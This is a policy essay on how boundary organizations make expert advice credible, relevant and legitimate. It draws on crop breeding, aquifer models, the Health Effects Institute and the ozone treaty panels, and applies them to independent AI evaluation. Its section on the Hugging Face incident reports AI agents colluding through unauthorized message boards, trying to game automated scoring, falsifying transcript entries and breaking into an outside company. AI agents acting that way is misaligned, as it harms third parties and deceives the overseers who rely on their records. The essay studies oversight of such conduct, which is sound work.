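Scientists in conventional crop breeding programmes put credibility ahead of relevance and legitimacy. They kept farmers out because they feared that farmers' involvement would make it impossible to standardize field trials. The resulting crops satisfied other scientists, but often did not taste, store or grow as farmers wanted. The international maize and wheat centre in Mexico later tried several ways of sharing the work between farmers and breeders, but in 2002 it was too early to know the effects.

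In the Canadian cod fishery, by contrast, a fairer process might also have produced better science. Government scientists estimated the stock off Newfoundland and Labrador partly from the catch rates of offshore fleets. They had no comparable way to include the falling catches of inshore fishermen, who complained that the process considered only one side's observations. The stock then collapsed. The fisheries department later opened its assessments to more participants, and preliminary interviews suggested that both legitimacy and credibility had improved.

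In *From regional climate models to usable information*, the philosopher of science Jebeile (2024) gives a more definite account of when the attributes conflict, using the climate scenarios that Swiss scientists published in 2018. The scientists converted European simulations from a 12-kilometre grid, which was too coarse for local planning, to a 2-kilometre grid. Many users also wanted information other than temperature and rainfall. A farmer worried about drought needs to know how dry the soil will be, which scientists must work out from rainfall, evaporation and the earlier state of the soil. Every such step adds uncertainty. Jebeile concludes that climate modellers cannot avoid a trade-off between relevance and credibility, but can make the process as legitimate as possible without making the information less credible.

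The conflict Jebeile describes has a different cause from the one Cash and colleagues stress. A fair procedure can protect scientists from suspicion of political influence, but it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from answering a more specific question. Jebeile also uses "credibility" to mean something close to reliability, but the audience may not notice the extra uncertainty, and some users may even find a detailed local map more convincing than a coarse one.

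Alignment research has the same problem. A minister might want to know whether the tax office's AI assistant will mislead staff. To answer using the reward-seeking study, an adviser has to generalize from one training run to others, from snapshots without safety training to a finished product, and from programming to office work. Each step makes the answer more relevant to the minister's question but less well supported by the study.

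### Aquifer models in Nebraska and Texas

Cash and colleagues compared places with and without deliberate boundary management to test whether it helps. One comparison comes from the Great Plains, where Cash had earlier studied county educators and the shrinking High Plains Aquifer.

In southwest Nebraska, a water management district covering several counties worked with one such educator, the local extension agent, to build computer models of the groundwater. The work began in the 1970s and went through many rounds. Farmers and state managers asked, for example, what would happen if the district capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Scientists from the US Geological Survey contributed complex modelling and arranged peer review. University researchers added economics and agronomy, while the district's technicians measured local wells.

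The district's manager and the extension agent acted as brokers. They passed users' questions to the scientists but left the scientists in control of the research, an arrangement that Cash and colleagues call a "selectively permeable" boundary. Both brokers answered to more than one authority. The manager was hired and could be fired by a locally elected board, and also had to follow state regulations. But the board and the state are both political authorities, so only the agent fits Guston's strict criterion.

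Several districts in Texas had no such links. By the late 1990s their managers saw a need to limit pumping, but they had little contact with university researchers, federal scientists or state officials. They lacked information to convince local people that regulation was worthwhile or to show which rules would work. At the end of the decade they began to form these relationships and to build models like those elsewhere in the region.

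The comparison supports the view that intermediaries help people produce useful models. It provides less evidence about thresholds, because the Texas districts had hardly any models for an audience to reject. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the intermediaries. State water law, research funding and the political strength of irrigators could each explain some of the difference. Cooperation may also have come first, if intermediaries find it easier to work where farmers and officials already get along. A better test would compare the Texas districts before and after they changed course and made the connections.

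### El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa

The other comparison concerns El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that changes rainfall in many parts of the world. Severe episodes in the early 1980s and 1990s led scientists to develop forecasts. In 1994 US government agencies, the universities of Hawaii and Guam, and local water, farming and emergency services set up the Pacific ENSO Applications Center to make the forecasts useful on Hawaii, Guam and other islands with ties to the United States.

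The centre's staff met regularly with water managers, farmers, emergency officials and the fishing industry to explain El Niño and learn what they needed. Local managers supplied rainfall and streamflow measurements, which the modellers combined with their larger models to forecast, for instance, the flow of a particular stream or rainfall on one side of an island. These forecasts were more relevant because they described familiar places, and more credible because they drew on the managers' own data. The managers also had some real power, because they could stop working with the centre if the forecasts were no use to them, and the centre needed their data.

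Southern Africa had no equivalent organization. The International Research Institute for Climate Prediction, which Guston had offered as an example of a boundary organization, filled part of that role from New York, but it struggled as a foreign organization and needed local institutions to make its forecasts legitimate. Forecasts reached farmers late, and many farmers did not know how to interpret them. Forecasters were still working out how to explain probabilities to people deciding what to plant.

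Here too, the places differ in more than the intermediary. The Pacific centre served a few islands with steady American support, while southern Africa has several governments and very many small farms. Cash and colleagues also cite research suggesting that some farmers might have been unable to act on a forecast. A farmer who cannot afford different seed gains little from knowing that the rains will fail. Calling this a lack of relevance would stretch the word to cover poverty as well as faults in the forecast, and an intermediary can correct only the faults.

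### What "effective" can mean

Whether these organizations were effective depends on what the word means. Writers on the subject use it in three senses:

- The principals are satisfied. Researchers and politicians both continue to support the organization and neither feels that the other has captured it. Guston's account of stability is mainly about this.
- The audience uses the information. The use may be concrete, when a finding directly shapes a decision, or conceptual, when it gradually changes how people think about a problem.
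- Policy or outcomes change. A government adopts a rule it would not otherwise have adopted, or the aquifer falls more slowly than it would have done.

An organization can succeed in one sense and fail in another. The long collaboration in Nebraska suggests that the participants were satisfied, and managers could use the models to compare regulations. But Cash and colleagues give no figures on whether farmers pumped less as a result. A report on reward-seeking might please both ministers and researchers without influencing any decision. It might persuade a government to require audits that companies then carry out badly. Or a minister might read it closely and reasonably decide to wait for a second training run, in which case the report would have been used without changing policy.

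The senses also differ in how easily researchers can study them. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, a study of policy pilots, concentrates on how the pilots affected decision-makers' views. The effect of the evidence on a decision would be difficult to demonstrate because so many other things influence the decision. Concentrating on views is sensible for one study, but if most researchers do it, the literature will contain far more evidence about opinions than about policy.

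### How strong the evidence is

Cash and colleagues drew on earlier literature, workshops with practitioners and their own case research on water, El Niño forecasts, crop breeding and fisheries. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, their 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies. However, their 2002 paper gives no rule for choosing the cases, and they developed the framework partly from the same material that supports it. The paper therefore presents its recommended mechanisms, such as accountability to both sides and active mediation, as hypotheses. Cash was similarly careful in 2001, when he described his High Plains work in *In Order to Aid in Diffusing Useful and Practical Information* as a "preliminary test".

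In most of the cases, researchers judged the attributes after they knew the outcomes. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations*, a later work on regional centres that supply satellite data, illustrates the difficulty. It attributes the centres' legitimacy to their location in respected regional institutions, their credibility to leading scientists and their relevance to the involvement of users. Each explanation is plausible, but if the centres had failed, an analyst could as easily have blamed remote scientists or users with conflicting demands.

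Some studies use the attributes themselves as the measure of success. Cash (2005), in *So What?*, explains that the Great Plains process had a better outcome because a wider audience saw its products as relevant, legitimate and credible. Clark and colleagues, in their study of tropical agriculture, used the same three attributes to judge whether boundary work was effective. This is convenient when nobody can observe the final decision, but a study that counts these qualities as the result cannot test the central claim that credible, relevant and legitimate information gets used.

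Clark and colleagues were also concerned in 2010 that reformers were applying conclusions to the developing world when most of the evidence came from single local or national efforts in a few countries of Europe and North America, often in fairly simple situations. Applying those conclusions to AI is an even bigger stretch, because an AI company may prefer that a regulator not know how its model behaves, whereas a water manager and a hydrologist both want to know how much water is left.

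Later reviews found that weak evaluation is common in the field. *Building university-based boundary organisations that facilitate impacts on environmental policy and practice* (Cvitanovic, Löf and colleagues, 2018) reports that such organizations are seldom evaluated, and that the results are rarely published when they are. If successful organizations are keener to publish, the available cases will look better than the typical one. *Is this what success looks like?* (Karcher, Cvitanovic and colleagues, 2021) reviewed nearly 400 studies of exchanges between environmental scientists and policymakers, and found mismatches between the projects' aims, their claims and the evidence they offered.

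Other writers nevertheless state the claim more firmly than the evidence allows. Oliver and Pearce, in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a report for the British Academy, cite the 2003 article for the view that the three perceived attributes "determine" whether policymakers use evidence. Cash himself has been more cautious. Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, asked whether the model still helps amid digital change and "post-truth" politics, and described their support for it as tentative.

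The framework is most useful for helping an intermediary diagnose why a sound report went unread. It offers three explanations, each with a different remedy, and the cod and crop-breeding cases suggest that the explanations are real. The evidence for strict thresholds is much weaker, as is the evidence that a boundary organization, rather than money or goodwill, made the difference. An AI institute could gather better evidence on both with little effort by asking officials to rate each report on the three attributes when it appears, and having someone who has not seen the ratings check a year later which reports the officials had used.

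## Credibility when industry pays or holds the data

Officials have reason to doubt research on a product when its maker paid for the work or supplied the data. They often have to rely on it anyway, because the maker knows the product best and few regulators can afford to study it on their own. Apollo Research could measure reward-seeking in o3 only because OpenAI shared snapshots of the model. Air pollution research had a similar problem in the 1970s, so in 1980 the US government and the car industry set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to produce research that both sides would believe.

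### One institute with two opposed sponsors

In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry were fighting over emissions limits and the science behind them, including the first studies of carbon monoxide. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that endangered public health, and made carmakers prove that their products did not. Terry Keating, an EPA official who wrote the account of HEI in the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, explains that the law put a heavy burden on the companies but gave the EPA little more reason to trust their research.

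Charles Powers, then a vice president of the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran the EPA's work on vehicle pollution, proposed an independent institute and persuaded the heads of the major car companies to support it. The EPA and the industry each paid about $3 million a year, so neither could easily accuse the other of buying the results. Archibald Cox, a former special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal, chaired the board, whose members included the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs. The sponsors approve appointments to the board, but the board acts independently and appoints two committees of scientists.

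HEI's research committee asks the sponsors what they need to know, plans a set of projects and invites applications. Outside experts assess the proposals, and the board approves the choice of investigators. HEI signs a contract with them, which gives it more control than a grant would, and audits their work as it proceeds. A separate review committee then examines the draft report, commissions further outside reviews, and judges the study's quality and its implications for regulation. HEI publishes the committee's critique together with the investigators' report.

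Journals usually keep their reviews private, but with HEI's reports, an official who cannot judge the statistics can at least see where independent experts disagree with the investigators. Because HEI has two committees, the scientists who chose a study also do not make the final judgment on whether it succeeded.

HEI fits Guston's definition of a boundary organization only loosely. The principals who pay for it are the EPA and the carmakers the EPA regulates, while scientists exert influence through its committees. This arrangement may have been better for credibility, since the two funders were also the audiences most likely to reject an unwelcome result.

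### Good research that came late

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed HEI in 1993 and found that its research was high-quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. In Cash and colleagues' terms, HEI had enough credibility but too little relevance. The academy recommended a more varied research agenda, a strategic plan, better relations with sponsors, and new sponsors outside the car industry.

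It also advised HEI to relax its insistence on balanced funding. Equal shares had helped make HEI credible, but they also allowed the less willing sponsor to hold down the budget. The original agreement did not provide for increases, and the total had stayed near $6 million.

HEI responded by enlarging its board, studying pollution from sources other than vehicles, and reanalysing other researchers' data. The reanalysis work soon drew it into a national dispute.

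### The Six Cities reanalysis

In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published the Six Cities Study, which tracked deaths among residents of six American cities for years. A 1995 study did the same for a larger group, using data from the American Cancer Society. Both found higher death rates where the air contained more fine particles, which measure less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fossil fuels. According to HEI (2001), death rates were 17% to 26% higher in the more polluted communities after the researchers accounted for smoking and medical history.

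The Six Cities results played a critical part in the EPA's 1997 decision to set new national limits on particles. Both studies had passed peer review, and the EPA's scientific advisory committee had examined them. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists still demanded the original data. Scientific doubts did remain, because the communities differed in income and other pollutants as well as in particles, and participants' smoking, weight or exposure might have changed over the years.

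The records contained private medical information, so the researchers could not publish them. But if they refused to share the data, critics could suspect them of hiding something. Harvard and the American Cancer Society therefore asked HEI to organize a reanalysis and agreed to give the data to an independent team that HEI would choose. Krewski, Burnett and colleagues published the results in 2000 as *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study*.

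The first part checked the data and the calculations. For a sample of participants in the Six Cities Study, auditors compared the file that the Harvard team had analysed with the original questionnaires and death certificates. They found discrepancies in four items and none in the rest:

| Item | Records checked | Discrepancies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to dust at work | 249 | 14 | 5.6% |
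| Exposure to fumes at work | 249 | 15 | 6.0% |
| Date of death | 250 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Cause of death | 250 | 2 | 0.8% |

The auditors also found a programming mistake that had made the original analysis stop counting some participants too early in five of the six cities. Correcting it added 14 deaths and 928 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year), or about 1% of the total. The team then recalculated the results and reproduced almost all of them, including the best-known finding, that the death rate was 26% higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. Errors in 6% of the answers about dust and fumes could hardly have produced a difference that large.

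An audit can show that researchers calculated correctly from accurate records, but not that they chose a suitable statistical model. The second part therefore repeated the analyses with different models and assumptions. The critics would have been right if the link between particles and deaths had disappeared once the team allowed for local incomes, for example. The link survived these tests, but it was stronger among people with less education, and sulphur dioxide was also associated with higher death rates. The reanalysis therefore did not settle how much of the harm came from particles alone.

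The reanalysis weakened an argument for overturning the 1997 limits, which was that nobody outside the original teams had checked the data. It came three years after the limits, so it cannot have caused them. Governments also used the two studies to estimate how much air pollution shortens lives, as the EPA did in 1999 and the UK Department of Health in 2001.

Carmakers had paid about half of HEI's budget, yet HEI confirmed a finding that was likely to cost them money. That is better evidence of independence than any rule in a charter. HEI also published results that suited industry better. In a study of the 90 largest US cities, HEI's investigators estimated that daily deaths rose by 0.5% for every extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air. An earlier analysis of eight studies had put the increase at 1%. HEI suggested that part of the gap might arise because journals tend to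 publish positive results.

In 2002 the investigators discovered that default settings in their statistical software had inflated even the lower figure. HEI's reviewers had not noticed the problem. Publishing a critique makes disagreement visible, but reviewers can still miss errors.

### HEI's funding today

The equal shares have not lasted. The EPA gave HEI $25 million for the five years to March 2020, according to EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2015-2020)*, or an average of $5 million a year. HEI's latest accounts show much less EPA money for its main programme, and more for a newer one on energy:

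| Income, in millions of dollars | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Industry contributions | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Other | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total (rounded) | 13.0 | 13.3 |

The government still gives the Health Effects Institute (HEI) more money overall than industry does. But if industry's money goes mainly to air pollution research, companies now supply about 70% of the two sponsors' spending on that research. HEI still has its independent board and separate committees, so the research isn't necessarily biased. But anyone who dislikes a finding can now object that industry funded it, which is the objection HEI's founders had tried to prevent.

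Much of the favourable evidence about HEI comes from people with ties to it. Keating worked for one of HEI's sponsors and later managed the EPA's grant to it, and Powers helped to found it. The National Academy, which was more independent, gave it a mixed assessment.

### The tobacco industry's research council

A research body can have eminent scientists and an advisory board and still serve one side. In January 1954, as evidence grew that smoking caused lung cancer, American cigarette companies announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would pay for independent research on smoking and health. The body they created, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, had a distinguished scientific director. Its advisory board of outside scientists awarded grants to university researchers, who could publish what they found.

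The tobacco companies had planned the council with a public relations firm, and they were its only sponsors. Much of its money went to general research on the biology of disease rather than to whether smoking caused it. Company lawyers also selected "special projects", which bypassed the advisory board and could supply helpful witnesses in lawsuits. The companies cited the continuing research as a sign that scientists had not settled the matter. They agreed to close the council in 1998 under a settlement with US states, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had used it in a scheme to deceive the public.

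Many of the tobacco council's studies may have been sound. The bias was in which questions the council paid scientists to study, and in what the tobacco companies told the public before the results were in. Unlike the council, HEI had a second sponsor with opposite interests, which would have objected if the research committee had avoided the health effects of exhaust.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that AI companies could delay regulation in a similar way. It cites an earlier survey in which most of the academic computer scientists had received money from large technology companies or worked for them. It also reports that a 2024 article calling for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence omitted business affiliations for five of its seventeen authors. A note later added to the article discloses that several authors had unlisted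 affiliations, but not which ones.

These ties show a motive for bias, but they don't show that any particular study is biased. HEI took millions from carmakers and still confirmed the harm from particles, and OpenAI staff helped produce the reward-seeking study, which doesn't reflect well on OpenAI's training methods. Casper and colleagues are more persuasive about timing. If companies hold most of the evidence, a government that waits for better evidence before requiring any disclosure may wait indefinitely. They therefore want the first regulations to make AI risks easier to study.

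### Who pays AI evaluators, and who lets them in

HEI differs from the tobacco council in who pays, who controls access to the data, who decides what to publish, and who reviews the work. An official can ask the same questions about an AI evaluator.

METR depends less on industry money than HEI ever has. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does accept a significant amount of free use of the companies' models. It lists foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute among its donors, and earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

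Access is a greater difficulty than funding. Anyone can measure the air in Steubenville, and a carmaker that disliked HEI's results could stop paying but could not prevent HEI from studying exhaust. Outsiders can examine an unreleased OpenAI model only if OpenAI lets them, however, and an AI company that dislikes an evaluator's results can refuse it access to the next model.

Some companies have nevertheless given outsiders considerable access. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence about whether AI agents might cause harm inside the companies. By METR's account, each company could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report. The access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed, according to its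 June progress report (METR, 2026).

METR has also done work similar to that of HEI's review committee. It read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and published a critique in March 2026 (METR, 2026). Anthropic revised the report, and METR published reviews of both versions with an appendix on the differences. In May, METR did the same for Anthropic's analysis of the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore compare the company's argument with an outsider's objections. But Anthropic chose to invite the review, whereas HEI's board appoints reviewers whether or not an investigator wants them.

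### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills. Some of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages and looking for ways to cheat the automated scoring, and many then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not realize its agents had broken in until a week later.

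OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. About 7% of the transcripts (logs of each agent's actions) contained entries the agents had falsified, though only in small experiments.

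The agents acted as if a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any solution reached by cheating, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. This looks like the behaviour that worried Højmark and colleagues, since the agents went to great lengths to satisfy a grader and disregarded what their developers wanted. An official might reasonably ask whether OpenAI's training had produced this behaviour. The investigators could not answer, because the agreed scope excluded how it arose in training.

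### What METR could see and publish

The table compares METR's investigation with the Six Cities reanalysis and the tobacco council.

| Question | Six Cities reanalysis | Tobacco council | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | HEI, with money from the EPA and carmakers | Cigarette companies | METR's donors, but OpenAI gave about $400,000 of free model use |
| Who controlled the data? | Harvard and the American Cancer Society, which agreed to share it | Companies kept their internal research secret | OpenAI |
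| Who decided what to publish? | HEI | Grant holders, but lawyers managed the special projects | METR, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Who reviewed the work? | A separate committee, in print | An advisory board, except for the special projects | OpenAI commented on drafts, and no separate committee printed a critique |

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days at its offices, but they spent six days there over three visits. They returned because their early drafts had pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded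 that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages.

This check resembles HEI's audit and gives good reason to trust the account of what the agents did. But HEI's auditors could go further because they had death certificates and questionnaires to compare with the researchers' file. METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, although it saw no sign of redaction.

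The limits on scope were more serious. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans to prevent a recurrence. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one on whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. That question was fair, but its answer could also shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

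The investigators could not run experiments on the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had restricted its own researchers' access too. The three investigators also had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. It sometimes missed data, and its summaries often reflected the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators noticed no lies, but could not rule them out.

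OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version and cut some details of how the unreleased model had been trained and used. As a useful safeguard, METR negotiated a statement at the front of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

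METR acknowledges in a footnote that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it shows that a company's control over future access can influence a report. HEI's sponsors have less of this power over any single study, because they fund the institute as a whole and its board selects the projects.

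The report is therefore strong on what the agents did during one week, but has little on why they did it or whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. Still, outsiders usually get far less. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. Casper and colleagues note that, by contrast, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023.

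OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes METR and Redwood's work as a "third-party assessment" and says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. METR neither saw the report before publication nor checked its claims. Officials who read that outsiders assessed the incident should therefore not assume that those outsiders endorsed OpenAI's whole account. The same caution applies to anyone who cites the account second-hand, such as the UN panel, which wrote its own brief on the incident.

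### Proposals for independent audits

METR had suggested a more regular procedure in July, before the investigation began. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations. The proposal would establish good habits, but a company could still refuse to follow it.

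*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors regularly verify developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would have secure access to confidential information, compare each company's practices with agreed standards and publish conclusions that others could rely on. According to the paper, other industries already use such auditors, and using them for AI would mean that governments didn't have to supply all the expertise themselves. Much would depend on who appointed the auditors, because an auditor that a company can hire and replace has a reason to be lenient, however much information it can see.

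Others want an investigator with legal powers. Arnold and Llerena, whose argument Common Dreams reported, object that everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They propose a US federal body that could demand documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel companies to hand over evidence. Some parliamentarians have also called for a legal right of access to AI models.

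In Europe, developers of the general-purpose models that the EU considers most risky are already required by law to report serious incidents to the European AI Office within 15 days, and the gravest within two, according to Fortune (2026). The European Commission confirmed receiving such a report from OpenAI about a separate incident, in which agents took over a German wiki, but would not say when it had arrived. In the United States, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI refused to answer. Mandatory reporting thus gives regulators information that legislators may not get by asking, though the public may still learn little.

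OpenAI cited intellectual property when it restricted quotations from the agents' reasoning, presumably because competitors could use them to learn how it trains its models. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work at OpenAI and is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, replies that outsiders inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also have intellectual property to protect.

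METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to reassure companies that worry about leaks. Only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. But these are METR's own rules, so companies have to trust METR to follow them. A public investigator could add legal penalties for leaks.

Both concerns are better reasons to limit what investigators publish than to limit what they see. Harvard and the American Cancer Society faced the same problem with their medical records, so they let a trusted team examine the data in confidence, and HEI published the results without identifying the participants. An AI company could likewise show investigators how it trained a model and let them report whether the training explained an incident, without revealing the method.

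METR's own concern that demanding terms may discourage companies from cooperating at all is harder to answer. A legal duty to cooperate would remove the choice, but legislation takes time. Until then, companies could at least agree the terms before anything goes wrong. OpenAI set the dates and negotiated the questions after the attack, when its staff already knew more about the incident than METR did. If OpenAI had promised in advance that investigators could trace an incident back into training and forward to its end, METR could have examined the months that the report leaves out.

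## Relevance: how the ozone panels answered questions governments had asked

The Health Effects Institute won the trust of both its sponsors, but reviewers found that its research often came too late for the decisions they faced. The expert panels of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had less trouble with relevance, because governments told the panels what information they needed and by when. A regulator that wants to act on the reward-seeking study could copy much of this procedure, although the ozone panels had advantages that advisers on AI lack.

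### Assessments before the treaty

Chemists developed CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) in 1928 as safe refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foams and as solvents. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases rise to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone but survives the reaction, so a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

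The first assessments, published by the EPA and the CFC industry in 1975, reached opposite conclusions about the costs and benefits of controls, according to TEAP (2007), the treaty technology panel's history of its own work. In 1977 experts convened by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) recommended a committee to review the research every year. The World Meteorological Organization published larger reviews in 1981 and 1985. By 1985 scientists predicted substantial ozone losses in the coming decades if emissions kept growing, though they could not yet distinguish any loss from natural variation. In 1986 two UNEP workshops examined the demand for the chemicals and the technical options for reducing it.

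In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to freeze and later halve CFC production and consumption. How far the science persuaded them is debatable. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) quotes the policy scholar Edward Parson, who concluded that for years scientific claims had no direct effect on policy. That changed after 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Delegates in Montreal agreed not to consider the hole, whose cause was still unclear, but Gareau thinks it moved every side towards precaution.

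### A treaty with a built-in review

Governments knew in 1987 that the cuts were probably too small. Article 6 of the treaty therefore requires them to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. At least a year before each review, they must convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them and what they examine. The panels then have a year to report.

Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, organized four panels in October 1988 without first asking governments, which endorsed his decision the following May. The panels covered atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The last two merged in 1990 and became the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP).

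In their first reports, in 1989, the panels told governments whether the existing cuts were enough and whether deeper ones were possible. The scientists calculated that even if every country complied, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double during the next century. The technologists judged that the world could cut the five controlled CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase them out completely.

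The panels also charted past and future chlorine levels, with a separate curve for each version of the treaty. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999) reprints the chart. Delegates could use it to compare the options without following the chemistry, and scientists could use the same curves to estimate ozone loss. The chart was therefore a boundary object, much like METR's time horizon, but it also showed what each decision would achieve.

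### How the technology panel answers a question

The Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a guide for new delegates, explains the procedure:

1. Governments ask a question at one of their meetings. In 1990, for example, they wanted to know the earliest feasible dates, and the costs, for phasing out methyl chloroform, a solvent.
2. A technical options committee for the relevant industry drafts an answer. The panel now has five such committees of about 20 people each, and some members work for companies that make or use the chemicals.
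3. The panel reviews the committee's report and forwards it without changing its substance. The committees work by consensus but must also report minority views.
4. Governments discuss the report in the middle of the year and decide at their annual meeting at the end of it.

Exemptions follow the same calendar. A country that still needs a banned chemical, such as CFCs for asthma inhalers, normally applies in January. A committee checks the application against the treaty's criteria, and governments decide later that year. The committee's advice therefore concerns a specific use of a chemical and arrives before the vote. The panel does not recommend policies, so governments can ask it what is feasible without handing over the decision.

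Tolba let the technology panel recruit from industry, whose engineers knew about new substitutes before anyone had described them in a journal. This made the advice more current, but some of the advisers' employers had a stake in it. The organizers therefore kept CFC producers off the panel until their companies supported the phase-out. According to the panel's history, the ban also covered the committees, but Gareau says it did not.

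Governments still rely on this arrangement. The panel's latest report informed delegates' discussions at a treaty meeting in July 2025, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

### An assessment governments had not requested

The Global Biodiversity Assessment had eminent scientists and UN backing, yet the governments it addressed largely ignored it. UNEP published it in 1995. It ran to more than 1,100 pages, and hundreds of scientists contributed. Robert Watson, who had also led the 1985 ozone assessment, chaired it.

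The main difference was who chose the questions. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which governments signed in 1992, gave them their own scientific advisory body. They had not asked for the biodiversity assessment, and its authors decided what it should cover. Cash and colleagues attribute its failure to a lack of interest among its intended users. Poor scientific standing is an unlikely explanation, since the same UN agency and chair had succeeded with ozone.

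A formal request might not have saved it, however, because it is harder to ask experts precise questions about biodiversity than about ozone. Governments could protect the ozone layer by controlling a short list of chemicals from a few manufacturers, whereas farming, fishing, logging and building all reduce biodiversity.

### Methyl bromide

The ozone panels were less successful with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to sterilize soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992. The new methyl bromide committee included manufacturers that had no alternative product to sell. Parson, whom Gareau quotes, says that manufacturers and many users fought to have the committee conclude in its 1994 report that no alternatives existed, then attacked the report when it came out. A year later, most members thought the world could halve production by 2001,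 while some thought production could stop completely and others thought it could fall by only a few percent.

In 1997 governments agreed that industrialized countries would stop using the chemical by 2005, except for "critical uses". The rules for exemptions were more lenient than those for CFCs:

| | CFCs and most other chemicals | Methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|
| Why the use matters | It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society | Losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" |
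| Alternatives | None is available and feasible | None is feasible for this user's crops and circumstances |
| Who judges whether the use matters | All the governments together | The government that wants the exemption |

In 2003 the committee reported that alternatives were technically and economically viable for all uses on strawberries and tomatoes. The United States instead relied on research, partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission, into how much business American growers would lose to competitors. It also threatened to leave the treaty. Governments then allowed it nearly 10,000 tonnes for these two crops in 2005, and by 2009 it held more than 90% of the world's exemptions.

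The committee had established that farmers could grow strawberries without methyl bromide, but exemptions also depended on whether the change would disrupt the market. The committee's advice was therefore less relevant than it looked. Better advice might not have changed the outcome, given how hard the United States pressed for exemptions. Still, the controls had some effect. American exemptions for 2007 came to just over 5,000 tonnes, compared with about 25,000 tonnes of use in 1991, though the 1991 figure includes quarantine treatments, which the treaty does not restrict.

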